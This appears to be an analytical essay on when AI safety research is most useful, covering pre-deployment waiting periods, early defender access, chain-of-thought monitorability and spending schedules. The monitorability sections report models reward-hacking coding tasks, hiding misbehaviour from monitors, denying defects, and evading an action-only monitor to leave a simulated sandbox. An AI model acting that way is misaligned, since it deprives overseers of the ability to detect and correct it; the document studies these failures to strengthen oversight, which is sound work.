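Many people's separate choices determine how far society comes to depend on AI. Employers change how they hire, software companies build products around a model, and individuals get used to asking a chatbot for advice. The danger is lock-in, where a practice becomes too expensive or entrenched to change, even if there is later evidence against it.

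Many businesses seem able to switch models quickly, judging by Vercel's figures on how soon traffic moves to new ones. Individual users may be more attached to a particular model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, 15 months after its release, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

Dependence on AI in general would be harder to undo than dependence on one model. Bengio and colleagues report early signs of declining demand for junior workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing, although they found no effect on overall employment. If firms stopped training junior staff for several years, they would later be short of experienced workers and could not quickly train more. Bengio and colleagues also report that tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, a small share of whom show patterns of increased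 loneliness. There is little evidence on when habits like these become hard to change, so it is difficult to say how long researchers have to study them.

### How many decisions reopen

Most of these examples concern software, which is much easier to change than a dam or a city. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. Even when a company doesn't change a released model, it soon has to make new decisions about the next one. With about two months between versions of Claude Opus, a study finished too late for Opus 4.8 could have informed Opus 5.5.

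Developers can keep updating models that stay on their servers, which is a good argument against hurrying most research on those models. If research misses a release, the resulting harm is roughly what the model causes before the next update. That harm is often small, but it can be large if the model helps someone carry out a serious attack in that time. The harm a model can do between updates also grows as models become more capable.

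The argument doesn't apply to published or stolen weights. It is also weaker for internal use, because code and research results produced by a model can remain in later systems after the company stops using that model. The next decision will only be better if someone uses the time to learn. Evaluators who get a week with every new model but never have time to develop better tests may miss the same problem each time.

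### Waiting before internal use

A company or government can postpone the decision instead of hurrying the research. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

One of the most detailed proposals comes from the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026). Before using a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), a developer would send an auditor its hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights. Staff could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed period, initially 10 days. The period might rise to 90 days because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. These include problems that appear only when many copies work together or when a model works on a long task.

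The rule would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. In an emergency, an auditor could approve early use of one checkpoint for a specific purpose, such as countering a model that was already causing damage. Developers could keep training during the wait. annawang considered blocking that too, but thought it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints. A pause in training would also let algorithmic improvements accumulate and take effect all at once when training resumed.

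Anthropic has adopted a shorter and narrower wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving future models, according to Lotz. Staff can presumably still use it for other work. Lifland (2026) notes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

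Fourteen days is about half the time the EU's code considers appropriate for most evaluations. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be longer than any testing time in the table above and would let evaluators develop some new experiments. It would still be far too short for most academic studies, since even preprints typically took about seven months in Gabashvili's data.

Nine months would be long enough for many of those studies. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggest letting companies use a model for AI research and development only once at least nine months have passed since it finished training. But academics could not study the model during that time without access to it. Amodei's proposed law would also require companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees,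 and Anthropic has begun working with some.

Several critics think the shorter waits would achieve too little. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. Research would continue during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that a 14-day wait might give humanity less than three extra months and argues that Anthropic should stop building such systems altogether.

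These critics want enough time to make superintelligence safe, which Lifland thinks will take many years. Evaluators who want to finish testing a model before staff rely on it need much less time. A 60-day wait could help them a great deal even if it hardly delayed superintelligence.

### Other ways to slow development

The AI Futures Project has proposed several other ways to slow development. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. Another is to make companies use perhaps 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and perhaps 25 percent for safety research, and publish the code and results of that research. The most ambitious is a legal limit on risk, with outside assessors judging whether each company stays below it. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best option in theory, but think it would need more preparation and could be hard to do well.

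The project later proposed a more specific plan. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay a rapid acceleration of AI progress by a year. A cap like this might help outside researchers more than a waiting period would, because they would have longer to study each public model if new generations came out less often.

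Any such rule would be hard to enforce because a company could claim to be waiting while using the new model on computers that nobody was checking. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore argues that auditors should verify how companies use their computing power before governments rely on other restrictions.

Companies might also submit unrepresentative versions for testing. If the waiting period could begin with any roughly similar checkpoint, a developer could submit an early one and keep changing the model during the wait. Evaluators already test versions that differ from the final product. METR studied an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK AISI studied an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. annawang's hashes would prevent this by tying each wait to one exact set of weights. But a company that fixed a fault in its model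 would have to restart the wait or ask for an exception.

The most common objection is competition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of AI companies, says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. A law that applied to all of them would remove this problem within the United States, but they would still face competition from China.

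*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That advantage might not last if export controls failed. Competition is therefore a stronger objection to a slowdown of several years than to a few weeks' wait that applies to every US company.

### Early access for defenders

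A company can also delay public release while giving some people early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before public release, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

Landolt and colleagues use game theory to model the benefit of giving defenders a head start. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backward from a patch that users have not yet installed. If both sides get a better AI model on the same day, attackers have fewer steps to complete. A head start gives defenders time to finish first. In the game-theory model, the best head start for Mythos was about 168 days, which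 reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release.

The figure of 168 days depends heavily on the assumptions. Landolt and colleagues chose the cost of delay themselves, and a panel of five AI-simulated experts estimated how quickly each side could work. When they modeled one vulnerability instead of two, the best head start was half as long, at 12 weeks. They also assumed that attackers would stay a generation behind until the public release. But open-weight models are only about four months behind, so attackers might catch up before the 168 days were over.

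*Beware delaying public deployment* warns that holding back a model can do harm if the company keeps using it internally. The public and most researchers would know less about what the most advanced AI could do, while the company could use it to move further ahead. The essay recommends against delaying public release unless developers also slow down development and internal use, though it accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Giving early access to a limited group that includes safety researchers as well as software companies would meet part of the essay's objection to delay, but the group would learn less than from a full release.

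### Deciding which research is urgent

A funder can decide whether to speed up a study by comparing when it would finish with when the decision closes. If the study would finish in time at its ordinary pace, there is no need to rush it. If even a rushed study would be too late, the money is better spent on preparing for the next such decision or on getting this one postponed. If only a rushed study would finish in time, speed is worth paying for provided that the result could change the decision and a mistake would be hard to undo.

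Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights in six weeks, and nobody knows whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. An ordinary academic study would come out many months too late, but an experienced team with prepared tests could finish in time for the developer to cancel the release or remove the dangerous knowledge. This research is urgent, and if the results are unclear, the developer should postpone publication.

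Now suppose a company is about to let a new model do much of its AI research and needs to know whether the model would sabotage the work. The stakes may be just as high, but a rapid grant to design a new test would probably not help. Under Anthropic's policy, the team would have 14 days, and Apollo could not produce a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 in less time than that. Funders should pay researchers to develop sabotage tests on existing models now, so the tests are ready for the next model.

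The third case is a chatbot that gives worse advice in languages that are rare in its training data, a weakness that Bengio and colleagues say current systems still have. The developer runs the chatbot on its own servers and can improve it in any update. A hurried study of one version would soon be out of date, so researchers would do better to spend longer on a test that also works for later models. If they find along the way that the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug, they should tell the developer that day.

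## Reasoning models: did research arrive before practices settled?

Developers trained models to write out their reasoning without intending it as a safety tool. People can learn from this chain of thought because of how developers happen to build and train the models, and other methods could make it much less informative. Research on it could therefore help most before developers settled on their methods.

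### Early differences between developers

By mid-2025, less than a year after the release of o1-preview, developers differed on whether to train the chain of thought directly. They all used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and an automatic grader rewards the successful attempts. Some also let a grader read the chain of thought.

Several Chinese companies that publish their models' weights shaped the models' chains of thought during training. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its chain in one language, and later used a harmlessness grader that read the chain as well as the answer. MiniMax trained the chain of its M1 model heavily against a grader, which turned out to favor long chains. Alibaba threw out example chains for Qwen3 that contained guesswork or contradicted the final answer, but did not say whether later graders read the chain.

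Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalizing a model for writing about misbehavior could remove the evidence and leave the misbehavior in place. Korbak and colleagues drew on this result in their July 2025 position paper, and Baker was one of its senior authors.

### The position paper

The paper came out ten months after o1-preview. It reported no new experiments, so experimental work did not delay it. Of its 41 authors, 22 worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

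Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a chain of thought to be informative. On hard tasks, the model needs the text as working memory. On easier tasks, it could do without the text but often writes out its reasoning anyway. This habit is less dependable, because training could remove it without making the model worse at the task. People can usually understand the text in both cases, because the model learned language from human writing and tends to use words as people do. But even on a hard task, the chain may contain only part of the reasoning.

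The paper describes four ways in which developers could lose this source of information:

- **More reinforcement learning.** If a grader rewards only correct answers, nothing keeps the chain in ordinary language. Some earlier models drifted away from readable English under this kind of training.
- **Direct training on the chain.** A developer might reward chains for being short, polite or well organized. The text could then reflect what the grader likes instead of how the model reached its answer.
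- **Indirect pressure.** The same weights often produce the chain and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers can also change its chain.
- **New architectures.** Some experimental models can carry out long reasoning in internal numbers, with no need to write it down.

A developer can change its rewards in the next round of training, but a new architecture is probably harder to abandon because the developer builds its software and a generation of models around it.

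Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create tests of monitorability and publish the results in system cards, the documents describing how a company tested a new model. They also wanted developers to consider the scores when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint.

They did not ask for a ban on training the chain of thought. A developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if the training made the model much safer. They also made no recommendation on whether to show it to users, because fear of embarrassment might lead companies to clean up the text.

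### Tests and an industry norm

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, October 2025) describes a simple test in which a language model grades chains of thought from 0 to 4 on whether a person could follow them and whether they contain all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. To check the grader, the researchers scrambled some chains and deleted steps from others, and the scores fell as expected.

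All five models tested scored above 95 percent of the maximum for both readability and completeness. DeepSeek's R1 scored 99 and 98 percent, even though DeepSeek had trained on its chain of thought. This is only mildly reassuring, because the test used hard problems that the model had solved correctly. It could not show whether R1 would mention something that a harmlessness grader had penalized.

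OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) followed in December with 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some change one thing about a task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought why the model's behavior changed. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions and check whether the monitor can identify the one the model used. The rest check whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. OpenAI's score multiplies the share of cases a monitor correctly flags by the share it correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

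In almost every test, monitoring a model's chain of thought worked much better than monitoring only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability, though OpenAI warned that much larger runs might. OpenAI also found that a smaller model with more time to reason could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI called the extra computing power this required a "monitorability tax".

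In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adopted much of the position paper's advice. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) cites the paper and recommends that developers publish monitorability tests and use the scores to guide their choice of algorithms, data and architecture. It also advises them, "all else equal", not to train chains of thought to "look nice". With the same qualification, it recommends architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal activity.

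OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, published in early 2026, was the company's first to report how well a model can deliberately control its own chain of thought, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. A low score is good for monitoring, and nearly all the models in the accompanying study scored low. OpenAI concluded at the time that models' reasoning was "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In April it released most of its test data and the code for its score (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), which let other developers run the same tests.

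### The accidental training disclosures

Avoiding training on the chain of thought proved harder than agreeing not to do it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases in which Anthropic's graders had access to chains of thought. Redwood studies the risks of misaligned AI, and two of its staff co-wrote the position paper.

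The earliest case involved Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic had apparently not decided clearly whether to avoid training on the chain of thought. Later, a technical error exposed less than 0.01 percent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. A separate error exposed about 8 percent of training episodes for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview. That error went unnoticed for a long time before Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report on Mythos.

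Redwood Research estimated that a few hours' work could have revealed the larger error, and that a process to catch most such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It suggested checking 100 random samples of what the graders saw. If 8 percent were faulty, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 4,000. But the same check would have only about a 1 percent chance of catching an error that affected 0.01 percent of samples. Redwood was guessing at Anthropic's internal procedures, and it noted that the company's safety case did not rely much on reading chains of thought.

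The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect training on chains of thought, scanned its past training runs, and found that some of its graders had also read the chains of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of attempts in at least part of training.

OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability. Giving graders access to the chain had no measurable effect on the rewards they gave, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly steady. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got a similar score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately let graders read chains and saw no important change in the properties it measured.

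OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings and added information in response to criticism. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI and says the evidence removed about 80 percent of the added concern about the affected models. The remaining concern is about rare statements that monitorability scores would not detect. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts and the grader marked down only those, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its score stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3 percent.

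In that example, the penalty would apply to 0.1 percent of 1.5 percent of attempts, or 15 in a million. The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake. The reviewer argues that commercial training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction of one could exceed the training in most published experiments. The error weakens this argument, but outsiders cannot tell by how much because OpenAI does not publish the size of its runs. Redwood Research adds that the evidence would not convince anyone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

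The norm had not yet succeeded as a safeguard, because it did little to protect the models that companies trained before noticing they had broken it. The two Anthropic errors affected models released after the position paper, and OpenAI's affected a model whose system card reported on its chain of thought.

The research still had an effect. In 2025 Anthropic had no clear policy on exposing chains of thought to training, but by 2026 it was reporting such exposure as an error, and OpenAI was searching for it automatically. Redwood could criticize both companies for falling short of a standard they accepted. MiniMax had not accepted that standard and trained on its model's chain of thought deliberately. In 2026 Anthropic mainly lacked a few weeks of engineering and someone responsible for the work, and earlier research would not have provided either.

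### Monitorability declines

In May 2026 the UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a broad review of how people oversee AI systems. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, academia and nonprofits. They identified more than 20 ways oversight could get worse, and concluded that it probably would unless developers acted. They considered the chain of thought the most informative source for monitoring, and thought methods that examine a model's internal activity were promising but not mature enough to replace it.

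The experts disagreed about whether architectures that reason without text would become dominant, and whether monitoring actions alone could prevent enough harm. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that some losses might go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that make oversight possible.

OpenAI was tracking monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two years after o1-preview. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its chain of thought was less likely to contain evidence of misbehavior, and it could sometimes escape detection when testers instructed it to.

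OpenAI also reports that Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior. If the monitors that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, some of this drop could be because they caught less misbehavior.

The tests gave OpenAI and everyone else a clear warning about the decline in monitorability. OpenAI still released Astra, but extended monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools. The release was compatible with the position paper, which had asked developers to weigh monitorability along with other evidence rather than let a lower score alone block a release.

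Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author, was working at OpenAI by then. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Korbak was "deeply worried" and wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring had "no good substitute now". Pachocki called on AI companies to work together on alignment and monitoring. Micah Carroll, another OpenAI researcher, wanted them to agree on shared limits so that competition would not reduce monitorability further.

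Around the time of the release, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, which can move some reasoning out of the written chain of thought. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler as saying that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. But the position paper and the Forum's brief had both treated monitorability as something to weigh against other benefits, not as a firm line.

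According to The Stack, OpenAI said it was confident that architecture changes had not caused the decline. The decline was correlated with Astra's greater ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning. If OpenAI is right, keeping the old architecture would not have prevented the decline. Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's claim because they don't have the model's weights.

In December AISI released test results for several recent models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that support monitoring were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The previous best among the tested models was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both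 times are estimates of problem difficulty, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

AISI also tested whether models could leave a simulated restricted environment without setting off a monitor that saw only their actions. In the least protected version, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of all test runs. If it refused equally often in the least protected version, it left undetected in about 16 percent of those runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release model with its safeguards switched off, so the success rate in ordinary use should be lower.

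This result suggests that watching actions alone is becoming less reliable, which makes the chain of thought more valuable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that one AI system typically monitors another by reading both its actions and its reasoning.

### Whether developers can reverse the losses

A paper from October 2026 suggests that some of the damage is repairable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for writing chains that carried more information about what they would do next. For each prompt *x*, the model wrote *n* chains, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, each followed by an output *o*. The reward for chain *i* was

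rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the output and |*o*ᵢ| is the output's length. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own chain than after the average chain for that prompt. If every chain makes the output equally likely, the chain tells a monitor nothing about it, and the reward is zero. Anwar and colleagues concentrated on improving the least informative chains. They also penalized changes in which outputs followed a given chain, to discourage the model from giving its words new meanings.

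They tested the method on models whose chains of thought had become less informative in three different ways. They had trained one model to write shorter chains, which lowered its monitorability score on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56 percent of that loss while keeping most of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent of the loss.

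Another model had learned to cheat on coding tasks under pressure from a monitor. After the repair, the monitor caught 37 percent of its cheating, up from 1.4 percent, with few additional false alarms. The model also cheated in 27 percent of cases, down from 86 percent. The last model posed as a customer service agent and denied product defects. After its repair, a monitor caught 93 percent of these denials, up from 40 percent, and the denials became less than half as common.

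Anwar and colleagues say their method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability, which overstates the mathematics result. They had also caused the loss themselves and knew how. Nobody has shown that the method works on a model as large as Astra or that its effect lasts through further training. If a model no longer needs written steps for a hard task, training may encourage it to write them anyway, but it would then write them only because of that training.

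The research still changes how serious a training mistake looks. A developer that accidentally trains on one model's chains of thought may be able to undo some of the harm in the next model. This could be harder if the developer has already used the damaged model's outputs to train its successors, a risk Redwood raised in both of its posts.

### The case against committing early

An early rule can also prevent developers from finding something better. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that rewarding good reasoning directly, known as process supervision, might make models substantially safer. A promise never to train the chain of thought would rule this out. The Frontier Model Forum also allowed for process supervision, noting that future research might favor it even if it reduced monitorability.

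The repair method strengthens this objection because it works by training the chain of thought, so a strict ban would have forbidden one of the few known ways to recover lost monitorability. Many of the experts AISI interviewed also thought training models to be more honest and forthcoming could become central to oversight, although most such methods were at an early stage.

This is a good argument against a permanent ban, but a weaker one against the norms that developers actually adopted. Those norms are voluntary and have many exceptions, and a company can drop them if research supports another method. Until then, developers can experiment on small models without training the chains of thought of the models they release. Holding off on that training in 2025 had relatively minor drawbacks and kept more options open.

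Rules about architecture could burden developers more. If reasoning without text became much cheaper or more capable, a company that avoided it while others used it would fall behind. A shared limit on how far monitorability may fall, as Carroll proposed, would leave developers free to choose their methods. But it would need a measure that companies could not easily game, and current tests may not meet that standard.

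### How much early research changed

OpenAI would probably have developed monitorability tests without the position paper. Its researchers already knew that training on the chain of thought could hide misbehavior, and the company used chains of thought to oversee its models. Google DeepMind employed 11 of the paper's authors and had similar reasons to study monitorability. The paper partly recorded what researchers inside these companies already believed.

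The paper most likely turned this belief into a common standard sooner. The Forum's brief came six months later and repeated much of its advice. Anthropic's change from having no clear policy to reporting errors is also consistent with this, though METR had been reviewing the company's risk reports and may have contributed. Without the paper, developers might have reached the same agreement some months later, though nobody can measure that difference now.

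Grants contributed little to these first decisions. Projects from the Schmidt call were not due to start until July 2025, the month the position paper appeared. Most of the early work came from people who already had salaries, computing power and access to chains of thought that companies did not show the public. Independent research has had a better chance to influence later decisions, such as whether to adopt training that repairs monitorability.

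There is little sign that this research influenced the Chinese open-weight developers. R1 came out in January 2025, only four months after o1-preview, so advice would have had to arrive very quickly to affect it. The later models show that publishing advice is not enough if developers have not accepted its goal.

Early research helped most clearly by giving OpenAI working tests nine months before it released Astra. OpenAI could compare the model with earlier ones, publish the decline and look for a cause. If the tests had come a year later, Astra would have been on sale for months before anyone could measure the change properly. OpenAI now says it will not accept further losses beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It does not specify the limit in the statement that The Stack quotes.

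## When a fixed research budget is best spent

A funder with a fixed budget for safety research can spend it now, when there is the most time to use the results, or keep some for later, when researchers will know more about the systems they need to study. Whether it is wise to front-load the budget, spending more early than late, depends partly on how much time is left, which nobody knows.

Most writing on this question concerns the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The writers ask how to divide money, labor or computing power over those years. Several built mathematical models, and the results differ a good deal on how fast to spend.

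### Reasons to spend early or late

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) sets out the main considerations for when to work on risks that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The main reason to wait is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that developers have built another kind, or that other people would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

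Research on current models can lose value much faster than that. For example, Zheng and colleagues found that their method for training models to handle conflicting instructions barely improved a newer model.

Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. A field heading in the wrong direction gains more from changing course sooner. People who learn a skill early have longer to use it. Early recruits can bring in others, so Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work. The training program MATS is a good example of this kind of growth.

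Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end can't fully make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this reason for starting early, since examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years was enough.

Ord concluded that people should first build up general resources, such as money, skills and supporters, and leave most direct research for later. He assumed there was plenty of time. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he expected most of the risk from AI to come 25 to 35 years later. A funder who now expects AGI within ten years has much less reason to put off direct research.

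### Preparing for AI that arrives soon

New recruits will not have done direct research in time if AI arrives before they finish training. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. Most people then thought the later period much more likely. But only people already working could prepare for AI in the earlier period, while many others would have time to prepare for it in the later one.

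Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. In that case, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort. An extra year of work adds ten times as much to that chance if the total is 10 researcher-years as it does if the total is 100. The value of an extra unit of work on the soon scenario (S), relative to the later one (L), is then

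v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where *p* is the probability of each scenario, *n* measures how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total effort people would devote to it in time. Researchers at the institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios, which multiply to 3.3. Work on the soon scenario was therefore about three times as valuable, although the scenario was only about a fifth as likely.

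In a second version of the model, research attracts more research, so early work on either scenario keeps growing until someone needs it. A single ratio replaces the last two: the amount of past work on the later scenario divided by the amount on the soon scenario. With a median estimate of 3 for this ratio, the result was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which made work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable as work on the soon scenario. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two versions.

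Only five to eight people supplied each estimate, and they disagreed widely. Their figures for the ratio of total effort ranged from 1.4 to 30. With a ratio of 1.4, the first version would also favor the later scenario.

The "soon" period runs until 2035, and many people now consider AGI by then much more likely than these researchers did in 2015. If the two scenarios were equally likely and nothing else changed, both versions would favor work on the soon scenario, by factors of 15 and 3. But much of the safety research since 2015 has studied the kind of AI that companies are building now, which lowers the result of the second version. If the soon scenario has received more work than the later one, the second version would still favor work on the later scenario. The first version now strongly supports direct research, provided its estimates of relevance and total effort are still roughly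 right.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people should therefore plan a portfolio of work that accounts for this uncertainty.

### How much to spend each year

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated spending schedules. They imagine one funder who controls all the money that donors have set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on gaining influence over AI development, and invests the rest. A simplified version, with research only, is

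dM/dt = rM − x

dR/dt = x^η

U = ∫ p(t) / (1 + e^(−l(R(t) − R₀))) dt

In the first line, money *M* earns returns at rate *r* and is reduced by spending *x*. The second line gives the growth of research *R*. The third gives the overall chance of success, where *p*(*t*) is the probability that AGI arrives at time *t*. The fraction inside the integral is an S-shaped curve, so a little research hardly helps, then each addition helps a lot, and eventually more makes little difference. *R*₀ is the midpoint of the curve, which is higher for a harder problem, and *l* sets the steepness.

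Cook and Corlouer set η at 0.3, so doubling a year's spending speeds up research by only 23 percent. This is a reason to spread spending over many years. In the full model, research also loses about 3 percent of its value each year as it goes out of date. Influence fades much faster, losing half its value in about three years.

The best schedule depended on when AGI would arrive and how hard it would be to make safe. The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in parentheses show the improvement over spending a constant 4 percent a year, split equally between research and influence. For the hard cases, Cook and Corlouer give somewhat different spending figures in different places.

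| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 6–8% (6% better) | 5–9% (2% better) |

"The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work" (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) estimated that donors were spending at most 3 percent of their capital a year on reducing AI risk, and concluded that they should spend at least 5 percent, and in some cases as much as 35 percent. The best schedule was usually 5 to 15 percent better than spending only each year's investment growth.

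These percentages are relative gains in the chance of success. With the standard inputs, that chance was about 32 percent, after a discount for other events that could make the work useless, so a 15 percent gain would add only about 4 percentage points. Halving the starting money lowered the chance to 22 percent, a loss of 10 points, which suggests that in this model raising more money can matter more than spending it on the perfect schedule.

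In Cook and Corlouer's model, money spent late was also very useful if the funder could tell that AGI was near. A six-month warning, during which the funder could spend 10 percent of the remaining money, improved the result by 36 percent. A one-year warning, with 20 percent available to spend, improved it by 56 percent. These gains support keeping rapid-response funding ready even if most of the budget goes out early. Expecting a warning also made it better to spend more beforehand.

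### What has changed since 2022

Several of the model's inputs are out of date, most obviously its estimate of available funding. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion held by donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, and assumed that at least $4 billion of it was for AI. The total included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after they published.

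They also assumed that the money would keep growing by 20 percent a year at first, because the movement's wealth had grown at about that rate since 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, that wealth had grown by only 6 or 7 percent a year. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate in the model, but that rate is still higher than what donors were spending.

More recent changes favor faster spending. Donors now hope to give far more to AI safety, and a richer funder in the model spends a larger share of its money each year. Expectations about AGI have also moved earlier since the model's standard input, a median date of 2040 from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that by 2025 Dario Amodei thought very powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis put human-level AI three to five years away.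 Heads of AI companies have commercial reasons to make such predictions, but for someone who finds them plausible, the 2030 column is the relevant one. A funder starting now has half as many years before 2030 as one who started in 2022, and would presumably need to spend even faster.

The model leaves out research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness. AI companies did most of the early work on monitorability, for example. If others will do most of the research anyway, a donor's own schedule matters less. The model also has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent no more than five minutes on some of them. Its finding that donors were spending too slowly is more believable than any particular spending rate.

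### Why another model recommends slower spending

A simpler model gives much lower rates. Dickens, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, found that spending should peak at about 3 percent a year if the median date for AGI is 2050. The best rate was 5 percent a year for the first decade if the median was ten years away, while it was best to spend nothing for 50 years if the median was a century away.

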